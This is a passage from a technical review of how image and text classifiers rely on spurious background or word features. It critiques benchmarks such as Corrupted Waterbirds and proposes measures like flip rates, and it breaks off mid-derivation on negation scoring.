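| Clear waterbird on water | 1,004 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear landbird on water | 175 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear waterbird on land | 53 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Blurred landbird on land | 175 | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Blurred waterbird on water | 53 | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| **Worst of these six** | | **0%** | **50%** | **100%** |
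| Blurred landbird on water (dropped) | 9 | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Blurred waterbird on land (dropped) | 3 | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| **Worst of all eight** | | **0%** | **50%** | **0%** |

A classifier that always uses the background therefore loses points on clear birds against the wrong background, and one that never uses it loses points on blurred birds because it has to guess.

### The scores

Ghosal and colleagues compared ordinary training (ERM), Group DRO with the usual four groups, conDRO with all groups split by context, and two versions of their own method, ENP. One version of ENP used the true contexts, and the other predicted them after learning from annotations on 10% of the training images.

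| Method | Training images with context information | True bird outlines at test time | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | No | 67% |
| Group DRO | None | No | 60% |
| conDRO | All | No | 73% |
| ENP, true contexts | All | Yes | 73% |
| ENP, predicted contexts | 10% | Yes | 72.8% |

The three methods with context information scored about 6 points higher than ERM and 13 points higher than Group DRO. ENP scored almost as high as conDRO with a tenth of the annotation.

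Ghosal and colleagues also measured how well the first stage of ENP recognizes blurred birds when it has fewer annotations to learn from:

| Share of training images annotated | Approximate number of images | Accuracy at recognizing the context |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 24 | 90% |
| 1% | 48 | 95.3% |
| 2% | 96 | 97.5% |
| 5% | 240 | 99.7% |
| 10% | 480 | 99.9% |

The accuracies in the first rows are less impressive than they look. If 5% of the birds used for this measurement were blurred, as in the rest of the dataset, a program that always answered "clear" would be 95% accurate. At 97.5% accuracy, the predictor could still miss half of the blurred birds, while at 99.9% it could miss at most 2% of them. So 10% annotation is enough for this task, but there is only weak evidence that 1% is enough.

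### Why Group DRO did worse than ordinary training

Group DRO is designed to raise worst-group accuracy. It does so by more than 25 points on the standard Waterbirds dataset, but it came last on Corrupted Waterbirds. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that methods need to use the context on this dataset. They report only the lowest of the six group scores for each method, but the way Group DRO works may explain its result.

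If Group DRO raises the weight of the birds on mismatched backgrounds until all four groups count equally, half of the weighted waterbirds are on water and half on land. The same is true of the landbirds, so the background no longer predicts the label. This teaches the network to ignore the background, which is correct when the bird is clear. But each group contains the same share of blurred birds, so the background stops predicting the label for them too, and training doesn't teach the network to use it when it can't identify the bird. The network then has to guess, and its 60% accuracy on blurred birds isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing.

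ERM makes the opposite mistake and keeps using the background. This works for the blurred birds that count towards the score but misleads ERM on clear waterbirds on land. Its score of 67% is close to the 60% to 69% it gets on the worst group of the standard dataset. So Group DRO probably lost to ERM because it ignored the background too much, which can't lower its score on the standard dataset.

The same argument may apply to conDRO. Ghosal and colleagues describe dropping the two unidentifiable groups from the score, but not from conDRO's training. If conDRO trained on all eight groups, its training also pushed it either to ignore the background for blurred birds or to memorize about a dozen mismatched ones. It might do better if its training also excluded those two groups.

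### How much the bird scores prove

The most obvious problem with the comparison is that ENP used the birds' true outlines, which let it hide most of the misleading background when the bird was clear. ERM, Group DRO and conDRO used the whole image. Since conDRO matched ENP anyway, a version of ENP that had to locate the bird might well have done worse than conDRO.

ENP got more than a quarter of its worst group wrong even when given the true contexts and outlines, so failure to recognize the context doesn't explain these errors. One possible cause is that ENP hides the background of every clear bird during training. The network can then learn how water and land relate to the label only from the 240 or so blurred birds, and only about 53 of those are waterbirds on water. ENP's main advantage in theory is that it learns from both contexts at once, but that doesn't help with a feature it uses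 only in the rare context.

A simpler system might do better by using a Group DRO classifier for clear birds and a separate background classifier for blurred ones. Group DRO reached 91.4% on its worst group in the standard dataset. Ghosal and colleagues report no bird result for separate classifiers. They also left out Just Train Twice because, they say, it always does worse than Group DRO. That isn't a good reason when Group DRO itself does worse than ERM. The claim is also wrong on the easy version of Spawrious, where Just Train Twice beat Group DRO by almost 10 points.

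The scores also have no error bars. The standard Waterbirds test set has 642 waterbirds on water, so a version of the same size would have only about 32 blurred ones. If those were a method's worst group, a score of 73% would have a standard error of about 8 points from the choice of test images alone, which is more than ENP's lead over ERM. If the worst group was the clear waterbirds on land, the standard error would be about 2 points, and the lead would be more convincing. Differences between training runs would add uncertainty in both cases.

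Dropping the two groups is reasonable, but it changes what the score means. In the full test set, the background doesn't help identify a blurred bird, so following it is no better than guessing. Without the mismatched blurred birds, the background is always right, so a classifier can score well by trusting it completely, even though it was wrong for about one blurred bird in 20 during training. Ghosal and colleagues mention that accuracy in the dropped groups is very low. This is expected if the classifiers follow the background, because guessing would get about half of those birds right.

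The benchmark could instead keep all the blurred birds and weight them by their share of the training data. A classifier that followed the background would then get 95% of them right, and one that always answered "landbird" would get 77%. This score would still reward using the background, but it would also count the cases where doing so fails.

The contexts are also artificial. Ghosal and colleagues applied the same strong blur to every bird they damaged, so each bird in the dataset is either clear or unreadable. In real photographs, objects become harder to recognize by degrees, and a classifier has to adjust how much weight it gives the background at each level of clarity.

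Backgrounds are also usually less informative than they are in Waterbirds. In 2026, Bersch and colleagues removed the objects from ImageNet photographs, filled in the gaps, and asked six representative models to classify what was left. The models picked the class of the missing object 13.3% of the time. This is far better than chance with 1,000 classes, but switching to the background would help a model classify far fewer blurred objects correctly than in a two-class task where the background is right 95% of the time.

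### Noisy Mountain Car

Ghosal and colleagues' second test, Mountain Car, is a stronger case for switching. A program learns to drive a car up a slope by imitating 100 demonstrations from an expert.

Earlier research had found that the program does worse if it also receives its previous action as an input. An expert often repeats an action several times in a row, so the program can imitate the demonstrations well by repeating its previous action, without learning when to change direction.

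In the noisy version, Ghosal and colleagues added heavy noise to the car's velocity in some situations. A good program should use its previous action as a clue to the car's direction in those situations and ignore that action in others.

A car that never reaches the goal gets the lowest possible score, −200, and cars that reach it sooner score higher. Each result is an average over 10 runs.

| Method | Score |
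|---|---|
| Never receives the previous action | −170.4 ± 9.7 |
| Always receives the previous action | −194 ± 4.6 |
| Tests by trial runs which inputs matter | −188.3 ± 7.2 |
| Collects more data where it is uncertain | −195.2 ± 4.2 |
| conDRO | −188.3 ± 4.3 |
| ENP, 10% annotated | −139.5 ± 13.6 |

In this comparison, ENP beat both fixed policies by a wide margin. The program designed to identify which inputs matter often excluded the previous action as irrelevant, although it sometimes needed that information.

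ENP is 31 points ahead of the next best method, but how certain that lead is depends on what the "±" means, which Ghosal and colleagues don't specify. The lead is almost six times its standard error if the ranges are standard deviations across runs, but less than twice if they are standard errors.

The result is weaker evidence of ENP's advantage over conDRO. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that conDRO did badly because it minimizes the worst error in imitating the expert, which isn't the same as reaching the goal quickly. The context was also very easy to recognize, since the feature predictor scored 100% on validation data. So the test shows that switching can help when the program almost always identifies the context correctly.

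### The Waymo driving test

The third test uses real driving data from Waymo. The task is to predict the path of a self-driving car from the recent movements of the car and the other road users. The model outputs six paths, and its error is the average distance between the true path and the closest of the six.

Using the human labels from Roelofs and colleagues, Ghosal and colleagues deleted every irrelevant road user from the test scenes and compared four ways of training the same model:

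| Training | Error after deletion |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.817 |
| Deletes road users at random | 0.815 |
| Deletes irrelevant road users, only in scenes labelled by humans | 0.801 |
| ENP: deletes road users predicted to be irrelevant, in all scenes | 0.774 |

ENP's error was 5% lower than that of ordinary training. Random deletions hardly helped, which suggests that the annotations mattered and that training on emptier scenes wasn't enough. But these results also lack error bars.

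The main limitation is that this test checks only whether a model predicts well without irrelevant road users. These are removed before the model receives the scene, so at test time ENP doesn't need to predict which road users matter. The relevant ones remain, and a model that ignored them would probably predict some paths badly. But the score combines such mistakes with every other kind of error, so you can't tell from it whether the model uses the relevant road users properly.

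A lower error after deletion doesn't even prove that the model has learned to ignore anyone. Roelofs and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2022, where they trained a model with and without deleting irrelevant road users:

| Training | Error on complete scenes | Error after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.395 | 0.408 |
| Deletes irrelevant road users | 0.373 | 0.389 |

The new training improved predictions on complete scenes slightly more than on scenes with deletions, so most of the gain came from general improvement in the model. To measure reliance more directly, Roelofs and colleagues calculated how much deletion changed the error in each scene, whether up or down. This change fell only from 0.150 to 0.138. Ghosal and colleagues report only the error after deletion, so one can't separate general improvement from reduced reliance in their results.

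Testing whether a model uses the relevant road users is harder. Roelofs and colleagues tried deleting them, which Ghosal and colleagues didn't. But the recorded path shows what the car did with those road users present. If a pedestrian made the car stop, stopping is no longer the right prediction once the pedestrian is gone. Deleting the relevant road users lowered one model's error in 42.7% of scenes, almost the same share as deleting the irrelevant ones (43.0%).

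Rahimi and colleagues avoided this problem in 2023 with simulated pedestrians. They could rerun a scene without one of the neighbours and record what the pedestrian did. They compared the true effect of each neighbour with the effect a model predicted. The models' errors were between 0.02 and 0.05 for irrelevant neighbours and between 0.33 and 0.72 for relevant ones. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because a model that ignored everyone would make almost no error on neighbours who have no effect. But one of the better models, which they examined more closely, usually underestimated the effect of relevant neighbours. If driving models have the same weakness, the Waymo test is aimed at the smaller of the two problems.

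### What newer datasets add

No published study from 2024 to 2026 appears to have reused or replicated Corrupted Waterbirds, and no newer benchmark appears to combine unreadable objects, misleading backgrounds and a worst-group score.

The dataset that comes closest to requiring switching is *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, which Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) built from photographs of everyday scenes. They replaced an object in each photograph with others that fit the scene to varying degrees, such as replacing a laptop in an office with a large piece of ham. They then added noise to the object, the rest of the scene, or both, and asked six vision-language models, which take both images and text, to name the object.

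| Object | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with moderate noise on the object |
|---|---|---|
| Original object | About 80% | About 50% |
| Different object that fits the scene well | About 50% | Near 0% |
| Different object that fits less well | About 40% | Near 0% |

When noise made an object hard to make out, the models could often still name it if it was the scene's original object. Merlo and colleagues conclude that the models use the scene adaptively. But the models seem to infer one particular object from the scene, since even replacements that fit well became almost impossible to name. The original objects were also easier to name before noise was added, so the scene may not account for the whole difference between them and the replacements.

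The models didn't fully ignore the scene when the object was clear. For objects that fit the scene poorly, accuracy kept rising as Merlo and colleagues added more noise to the surroundings. The noise wouldn't have helped a model that switched perfectly, because that model would already have been ignoring the surroundings.

These results cover both helpful and misleading backgrounds and come from much newer models than ResNet-50, but they are averages for object naming. Merlo and colleagues didn't compare training methods, so the results don't help in choosing between ENP, conDRO and Group DRO.

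Other recent work tests only cases where the background helps. Joshi, Haney and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual fusion enhances robustness to image blurring*, blurred the objects in everyday photographs and left the backgrounds sharp, much as in Corrupted Waterbirds. A classifier that combined a network trained on objects with one trained on scenes was more accurate than the object network alone at almost every level of blur. Every photograph kept its original background, so the experiment couldn't penalize a classifier for relying on the background too much. *Improving Classification of Occluded Objects through Scene Context* (2025) also reports gains from using the scene when something hides part of the object, and notes that suitable datasets and baselines were hard to find.

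Much of the material for a better benchmark already exists. ImageNet-OOC1k, a dataset that Bersch and colleagues published in November 2026, has cut-out objects from 918 classes, 1,137 empty backgrounds and a graded measure of how closely each object is related to each background. The objects are all as clear as they were in the original photographs. Blurring them by different amounts would turn the dataset into a test of switching, with many more classes than Corrupted Waterbirds and a gradual change between contexts.

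## How to measure whether a classifier switched

A better benchmark would also need to replace worst-group accuracy, which can be the same whether or not a classifier switches. In the two-context model, worst-group accuracy was 84.1% both for a classifier that switched perfectly and for one that used only the stable feature, so researchers have to report a score for each context.

Even separate accuracies for clear and blurred images don't show whether a classifier switched features, because accuracy depends on how well it uses features as well as which ones it uses. Two networks could both label 95% of clear birds and 80% of blurred birds correctly, one by using the background for the blurred birds and the other by being better at recognizing blurred shapes.

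A fall in accuracy on unusual backgrounds is also ambiguous, because the classifier may not have relied on the background. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) examined CLIP's errors on CounterAnimal, a collection of animal photos with common and rare backgrounds. CLIP got 32.1% of the images wrong with common backgrounds and 46.6% with rare ones. The paper estimated which part of the image led to each wrong answer, and attributed the error to the background if that part lay mostly outside the animal. Only 6.2% of the errors on common backgrounds and 7.3% on rare ones met this criterion. By that count, the background accounts for about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference in error rate. In most of the errors, CLIP confused similar animals, such as jaguars and cheetahs.

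That count may be too low, because a missing background can also cause errors. Suppose a forest background usually leads CLIP to answer "jaguar" when an animal's spots could fit either a jaguar or a cheetah. Given a jaguar without the forest, CLIP may answer "cheetah" because of the spots. The method would then attribute the error to the animal, even though CLIP would have been right with the usual background.

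### Swapping the background and counting flips

A more direct test is to change the background, keep the object exactly as it was, and compare the outputs. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, do this with Waterbirds and with UrbanCars, a similar dataset in which both the background and a nearby object can mislead. They keep the bird or car fixed and remove or replace one misleading feature. Their measure is:

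reliance = score of the predicted class in the original image − score of that class in the edited image

A drop in the classifier's score after an edit can reveal that it relies on the edited feature, even when the label stays the same. Wang and Lu discard pairs where the editing failed or left obvious traces. They also discard pairs where the score hardly fell, because they want to study what a feature does inside the network once the network relies on it. Measuring how often a classifier relies on the background would require keeping the pairs where the score hardly fell.

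A simpler measure is the *flip rate*, the share of objects whose predicted label changes when the background does. In an invented example, we paste every bird in a test set onto a land scene and a water scene, then run three classifiers on both versions.

| Invented classifier | Flips, clear birds | Flips, blurred birds | Flips, all birds (5% blurred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switcher | 4% | 85% | 8% |
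| Ignorer | 2% | 6% | 2% |
| Over-user | 60% | 92% | 62% |

Only the switcher has a low flip rate for clear birds and a high one for blurred birds. If we averaged over all birds and treated fewer flips as better, the ignorer would score best. Reporting only the difference between the two contexts wouldn't be enough either, because the over-user's rates differ by 32 points even though it follows the background for most clear birds.

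A network that can't recognize a bird may change its answer after any small change to the picture, so some flips have nothing to do with land or water. To check for this, we could replace one lake with another and count the flips. When we replace land with water, we should count only flips that follow the background, from "landbird" to "waterbird".

With two classes, accuracy contains the same information. A bird whose label follows the background is classified correctly on the matching scene and wrongly on the other, while a bird whose label never changes gets the same result on both. Therefore, if no flips go against the background:

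flip rate = accuracy on matching backgrounds − accuracy on mismatched backgrounds

If the over-user gets 99% of clear birds right on matching backgrounds, it must get 39% right on mismatched ones. Ghosal and colleagues could estimate flip rates for Corrupted Waterbirds from accuracies they already have, but they would need to include accuracy on the mismatched blurred birds, which their published score leaves out.

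The ideal flip rate for blurred birds depends on how blurred they are. A classifier that weighs shape against background, as SFB does, should flip on every bird whose shape is unreadable, but on only some of the slightly blurred ones.

### Scores that penalize any use of the background

*Relative foreground sensitivity* (RFS) is a measure that doesn't need new backgrounds. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, add random noise to the object in one copy of an image and to the background in another. They then compare the classifier's accuracy on the two sets of copies:

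RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 × the smaller of ā and 1 − ā)

Here a_bg is the accuracy with noise in the background, a_fg is the accuracy with noise in the object, and ā is their average. The denominator is the largest difference possible with that average, so RFS always lies between −1 and 1. A positive score means that noise in the object lowers accuracy more than noise in the background does.

To see how RFS treats switching, consider three more invented classifiers:

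| Invented classifier | Accuracy, noisy background | Accuracy, noisy object | RFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switcher | 95% | 85% | 0.5 |
| Ignorer | 95% | 55% | 0.8 |
| Over-user | 60% | 90% | −0.6 |

The switcher matches the ignorer when the background is noisy and beats it by 30 points when the object is noisy. Its RFS is still lower, because it uses a clean background to identify a damaged object.

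Moayeri and colleagues used RFS to compare networks on about 5,000 test images from ten everyday classes, at seven levels of noise. RFS rose with the noise level for transformers but stayed about the same for ResNets. They suggest that transformers adapt to the noise by changing how much attention they pay to different parts of the image. The rise in RFS is not enough to show switching, because it could occur if a network is better at ignoring a noisy background or if it is worse at using a clean one. Looking at the two accuracies separately would show which.

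A higher RFS isn't necessarily better, and the 2022 paper acknowledges that spurious features aren't always harmful. Later that year, however, *Hard ImageNet* (Moayeri, Singla and Feizi) introduced a benchmark in which a higher RFS counts as better. It covers 15 ImageNet classes, such as skis, dog sleds and keyboard space bars, that have especially strong background cues.

The benchmark also tests what happens when the object is removed by painting it grey, painting a grey box over it, or covering the box with a neighbouring piece of the image. Lower accuracy after removal counts as better. The researchers tried to improve two networks by retraining the last layer, using noisy backgrounds and a set of images balanced between strong and weak background cues.

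| Network | Intact image | Grey object | Grey box | Neighbouring piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT (a transformer) | 96.8% | 84.2% | 80.5% | 81.2% |
| DeiT, retrained | 96.5% | 82.4% | 77.0% | 77.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.3% | 75.9% | 69.4% | 67.4% |
| ResNet-50, retrained | 91.3% | 72.6% | 63.6% | 63.9% |

Random guessing among 15 classes would be right about 7% of the time, so these networks can clearly infer a lot from the surroundings. The retraining results are less clear. ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 3.4 to 5.8 points on the images without objects, which indicates less reliance on the background, but it also fell by 2.9 points on intact images. Its RFS fell from −0.18 to −0.23 at the lower noise level, which indicates more reliance on the background.

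The bigger problem is that a grey box over a ski could mean either that there is no ski or that something is blocking the view. "Ski" is the wrong answer if there is no ski, but if the ski is hidden, a classifier that has to choose one of the 15 classes should use the snow and the skier to guess "ski". The benchmark treats both answers as failures, so a classifier that switched perfectly would do badly on it.

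*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) avoids this ambiguity by using real photographs that show a spurious feature but not the object that usually goes with it. The score is the chance that a classifier gives the object's class a higher probability on a photograph that contains the object than on one that contains only the spurious feature. A perfect classifier scores 1. Every tested model trained only on the standard ImageNet collection relied heavily on spurious features. This is good evidence of misuse, but the test has no images where the background should decide the answer.

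### Graded tests from 2026

Several benchmarks from 2026 vary the surroundings by degrees. Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *ContextShift*, test object detectors, which have to find the objects in a picture as well as name them. They move objects onto new scenes and score how well each object fits its scene by *normalized pointwise mutual information* (NPMI):

NPMI = log[p(object and scene) / (p(object) × p(scene))] / −log p(object and scene)

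The score is 0 if the object and the scene occur together as often as chance would predict, negative if they do so less often, and close to 1 if each almost always appears with the other. For example, if boats appear in 2% of photographs, harbours in 1%, and both in 0.8%, they occur together 40 times as often as chance would predict, and their NPMI is about 0.76.

Zlotnikov and colleagues tested five detectors on images with a single object. New natural backgrounds increased the number of missed objects by 90% to 227%, while false alarms fell. Average precision, the usual summary score for detectors, only partly reflected the increase in missed objects. One detector, YOLO26M, kept about 93% of its average precision even though it missed 159% more objects.

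Accuracy peaked at middling NPMI, where the scene was moderately typical of the object, and fell towards both ends. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that unusual scenes offer too little support, while very typical ones create specific expectations that the new picture doesn't meet. They report the same pattern in unedited photographs, so pasting probably doesn't explain all of it.

Bersch and colleagues also paste objects onto new scenes but measure fit differently. An image classifier's last layer contains a list of weights for each class, and classes that look alike tend to have similar lists. The distance between two classes is:

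distance = 1 − cosine of the angle between their lists of weights

Bersch and colleagues measured the distance between the pasted object's class and the class of the object originally in the scene. They put the distances from ten classifiers on a common scale and averaged them. In all 35 models, accuracy fell steadily as the distance grew. This result held after they controlled for the object's size and position, and when they took the distances from several independently trained networks. But distances based on word meanings or on a dictionary-like hierarchy gave quite different curves.

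The two studies use different tasks and different scales, so their curves don't contradict each other. They show that there is no single way to grade how misleading a background is. Researchers have to choose a scale, and the shape of the result may depend on that choice.

Both studies vary the background while keeping the object's appearance the same. A model that switched perfectly would ignore the background whenever the object was clear, so its curve would be flat. A slope therefore indicates that the model overuses the background, or at least has some difficulty with the pasted images. The slope doesn't measure whether the model would use the background properly when the object was hard to see.

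Bersch and colleagues also looked inside one transformer to find out why it failed. Some of its answers were wrong even though many of the small patches into which it divides an image pointed to the right object. In those cases, other evidence outweighed the evidence for the object, which is close to a direct observation of a failure to switch. Re-weighting the patches raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the images used to develop the method. However, most of the decline with distance came from images where few patches pointed to the right object.

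In a study of image retrieval, Meivar and Avidan (2026), in *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free*, keep the object fixed and gradually reveal its surroundings. A network has to match an object in one photograph with an object of the same category in a database of about 845,000. At first, only the object is visible and everything else is grey. The researchers then widen the visible border in steps from 5 to 50 pixels, and finally show the full image. At every step, they build the network's description of the object from the same region. Their score is:

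retention = accuracy with only the object visible / accuracy with the full image

Across ten networks, retention ranged from 28% to 67%. It depended strongly on the size of the object:

| Network | Smallest third of objects | Middle third | Largest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G/14 | 30% | 67% | 98% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 24% | 61% | 92% |
| SigLIP2-L | 18% | 37% | 84% |
| Average of ten | 20% | 42% | 80% |

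Small objects are harder to identify, so we would expect this pattern from networks that use the surroundings when the object alone isn't enough. In every network, removing the surroundings also broke at least four times as many matches as it fixed. But these scores only compare an object's own surroundings with a grey fill, so they don't show whether the networks would stop using misleading surroundings.

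In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) used the design closest to the flip-rate example. They cut objects out of ImageNet photographs, resized them, and pasted each one onto either its own background or a random one. The table shows accuracy for objects in the centre of the picture.

| Share of image | ResNet-50, own background | ResNet-50, random | Gap | ViT-Base, own background | ViT-Base, random | Gap |
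|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 38.6% | 8.7% | 29.9 | 44.8% | 7.2% | 37.6 |
| 14% | 56.5% | 28.4% | 28.0 | 63.7% | 28.6% | 35.1 |
| 25% | 65.9% | 46.6% | 19.3 | 71.3% | 46.4% | 24.9 |

Both networks relied more on the background when the object was small, as a switcher should. The change is larger in proportion, with ResNet-50 losing 77% of its accuracy on the smallest objects and 29% on the largest. But even when the object filled a quarter of the picture, a random background lowered accuracy by 19 to 25 points. The networks seem to adjust in the right direction but still use the background far too much when the object is large.

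Pasting affects both columns, so comparing them is fairer than comparing edited photographs with unedited ones. However, Fatima and colleagues pasted whole rectangles, so each object kept a little of its old background.

With many classes, the gap also combines two effects: the loss of a helpful background and the arrival of a misleading one. Adding a plain background would separate them:

- help = accuracy on the object's own background − accuracy on a plain background
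- harm = accuracy on a plain background − accuracy on a misleading background

A classifier that switches should show almost no harm when the object is clear and a lot of help when it is unclear. Some harm is unavoidable when the object is unreadable.

### Does hiding the object bring out the background?

*Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, from June 2026, offers a way to observe background evidence in ordinary classifiers without retraining them. Many networks turn an image into a grid of cells, average the features of all the cells, and apply a last layer to the average. If that layer is linear, applying it to each cell and averaging afterwards gives the same result:

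score of a class for the image = average of that class's scores over all cells

Researchers can therefore read off a label for every cell. The study counted how often at least one background cell predicted the right class, before and after covering the object.

| Network | Object visible | Object covered |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 34.5% | 28.7% |
| EfficientNet | 55.3% | 24.6% |
| ConvNeXt | 55.2% | 34.7% |
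| Swin | 89.2% | 35.8% |
| MaxViT | 90.3% | 37.9% |

Background cells still indicated the right class in roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the images when the object was covered. On photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes labelled with 80 kinds of object, the rate was between 53% and 84%. So the surroundings contain evidence that a classifier could use in place of the object. Covering the object lowered the rate in every network. The drop was largest in Swin and MaxViT, probably because they pass information about the object to cells elsewhere in the image.

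For a few classes, some networks did the opposite. In a photograph of a garden spider, cells on the web were labeled "spider web" while the spider was visible, and some changed to "garden spider" when a mask covered the spider. This looks like switching, since the web becomes evidence for the spider once the spider is hidden.

A follow-up test makes that explanation doubtful. After an image generator replaced the spider with a realistic background, the classifier still labeled the cells on the web "spider web". Placing the same mask on this spiderless picture changed some of those labels to "garden spider", so the mask can cause the change even when it isn't hiding a spider.

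This doesn't quite prove that the change is an artefact. With the mask on, pictures with and without a spider are almost identical, so no classifier could be expected to treat them differently. A dark shape in the middle of a web might even be a good reason to suspect a hidden spider. The study advises caution about tests that cover objects. Placing the same mask on another part of the web would help show whether any dark patch has this effect.

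Masks can distort other tests in similar ways:

- A black region is unlike anything in ordinary training images. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) points out that a fall in accuracy may come from this strangeness and not from the missing feature, and it uses moderate noise instead.
- A grey object keeps its outline, which may be enough to identify it. The grey boxes in Hard ImageNet remove the outline but also hide more of the background, so the lower accuracy with boxes could have either cause.
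- The fill can become part of what the network describes. In the retrieval study, Meivar and Avidan found that when hiding the surroundings made a match fail, the network's description of the object had become slightly closer to objects on plain backgrounds than to objects of its own category.

The last problem may distort the retention scores, because a small object is surrounded by more grey than a large one. Some of the apparent need for surroundings may be caused by the fill itself. Replacing the grey with black, blurred or shuffled pixels barely changed the ranking of the ten networks, but the fill could still distort their scores.

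### Saliency maps compared with interventions

A *saliency map* colours the parts of an image that seem to have contributed to a prediction. It requires no edited images, so it avoids the problems of masks and pasted objects. Researchers can measure how much the coloured area overlaps the object.

These maps can miss large differences between models. Moayeri and colleagues compared their noise test with GradCAM, a common method that builds a map from the model's last grid of features. On average, the GradCAM maps overlapped with the object about equally well in all the models, even though the models had very different RFS scores.

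Setpal and Liu prove that maps from a related method, HiResCAM, aren't uniquely determined by a classifier's predictions. HiResCAM divides each class's score among the regions of the image. But the predicted probabilities depend only on the differences between class scores, so adding the same amount to a region in every class's map changes the maps without changing the prediction. Here is an invented example with two regions:

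| Map | Bird | Lake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Landbird | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Waterbird, with 5 added to the lake | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Landbird, with 5 added to the lake | 1 | 5 | 6 |

The waterbird class scores 3 higher in both cases, so the probabilities are the same, but the lake's share of the waterbird map rises from a quarter to two-thirds. Setpal and Liu solve this by subtracting one class's map from the other's, which gives 2 for the bird and 1 for the lake in both cases.

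A map that correctly shows which locations matter in the last layer could still highlight the bird when some of the evidence originally came from the lake. Wang and Lu ran a network on an image with a misleading background and on a copy without it, then copied internal values from the second run into the first, only at the background's location. In early layers, this undid most of the background's effect on the prediction. In later layers it did little, because the effect no longer depended on that location alone.

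Researchers can also use interventions to check the maps. Agarwal and colleagues used noise to replace the pixels that each map ranked most important, and tracked how quickly CLIP's accuracy fell. Averaged over the whole procedure, accuracy was 34.2% with GradCAM's ranking and 18.1% with their own, so their method was better at finding the pixels that mattered.

Agarwal and colleagues' method is a kind of intervention. It groups similar image patches, stops the network from attending to one group at a time, and records how much the match between the image and the class name weakens. It doesn't change the pixels, so it avoids black boxes and grey fills. They didn't compare clear objects with unclear ones, but one could use their method to measure reliance on the background in each context.

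Saliency maps are still useful for finding features to test. Moayeri and colleagues looked for images where the highlighted area missed the object, and found that networks were using water to recognize ships and twigs to recognize birds. Swapping the water or twigs, both in images where the object is clear and in images where it is unclear, would then show when the networks rely on them.

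## Words that should count in some sentences and not in others

Removing one word from a sentence can change its correct label, whereas replacing the water behind a bird doesn't change what kind of bird it is. "The film is not good" is a negative review, but it becomes positive without "not". A high flip rate for "not" could therefore mean that a classifier handles the negation correctly.

Researchers have often called both negation words and the names of films and directors spurious. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, argue that the two pose different problems. The title "Titanic" may appear mostly in positive reviews because search engines return positive reviews of famous films. The way researchers collected the data is then a *confounder*, a shared cause that affects both which titles appear and which labels come with them. The title has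 no effect on the sentiment, so a classifier should ignore it. "Not" does affect the label, but how depends on the rest of the sentence.

A word can affect the label and also correlate with it because of how people wrote the dataset. In MultiNLI, the classifier decides whether one sentence (the premise) entails a second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). The people who wrote the hypotheses often produced a contradiction by negating the premise. Negation does affect the label, and this habit strengthens the correlation.

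### Necessary words and sufficient words

Joshi and colleagues separate the two kinds of word with two probabilities, which they borrow from the study of causation:

probability of necessity = chance that replacing the word changes the label, among examples that have both the word and the label

probability of sufficiency = chance that adding the word produces the label, among examples that have neither

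Here is how they work for one word of each kind:

| | "Titanic" and the label "positive" | "Not" and the label "contradiction" |
|---|---|---|
| Example with the word | "Titanic is a brilliant film": positive | "The shop opens at nine" / "The shop does not open at nine": contradiction |
| After replacing or removing it | "Ip Man is a brilliant film": still positive | "The shop does open at nine": entailment |
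| Example without the word | "This film is dull": negative | "The shop opens at nine" / "The shop sells bread": neutral |
| After adding it | "Titanic is dull": still negative | "The shop does not sell bread": still neutral |

"Titanic" is neither necessary nor sufficient. "Not" is necessary in the first example but not sufficient in the second. However, adding "not" to a hypothesis that the premise entails usually produces a contradiction, so if entailed and neutral pairs were equally common, the word's probability of sufficiency would be about a half.

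Both probabilities are averages, so they may not hold for a single sentence. A film's title matters in "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic". Negation doesn't matter if the premise is "The woman was happy" and the hypothesis is that she angrily remarked "This will not work!"

To estimate necessity, Joshi and colleagues had a language model replace the feature in 20 random examples and then judged the new labels by hand. Necessity was 0.8 for negation and 0 for punctuation. It was 0.7 for *lexical overlap*, which is high when most words of the hypothesis also appear in the premise. With 20 examples, the standard error for negation is about 0.09, so the difference from punctuation is clear.

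Their definition of a spurious feature, 1 minus the probability of sufficiency, is less convincing because it leaves out examples that already have the label. In simple film reviews, adding "not" to a positive sentence nearly always makes it negative, so "not" would hardly count as spurious. But the rule "not means negative" fails on "The film is not bad", and the definition excludes the case of adding "not" to "The film is bad" because that sentence is already negative.

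Averages can hide a word's effect completely. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, look for pairs of similar sentences that differ in one word, such as "under the direction of spielberg" and "under the direction of kevin". They estimate a word's effect as the average difference between the two sentences' labels, which are +1 for positive and −1 for negative. Swapping "spielberg" for "kevin" doesn't change the label. Replacing "very" with "not" changes it by −2 in "very good" and by +2 in "very bad", so the average effect of "not" is zero, the same as for a word that has no effect. Wang and Culotta also use several other measurements, but they still classify each word as either "spurious" or "genuine" for all sentences.

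### How negation differs from a background

No fixed rule works for a background or a negation word, and in both cases the input shows how to treat it. The two cases differ in how the features combine. For a photograph of a bird, a classifier can add the evidence from the bird and the background, as SFB does, and give the background the same weight every time.

No such sum works for negation. Suppose a classifier gives each word a score, adds the scores to a constant c, and predicts "positive" if the total is above zero. With scores g for "good", b for "bad" and n for "not", it needs:

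- "good": c + g > 0
- "not good": c + g + n < 0
- "bad": c + b < 0
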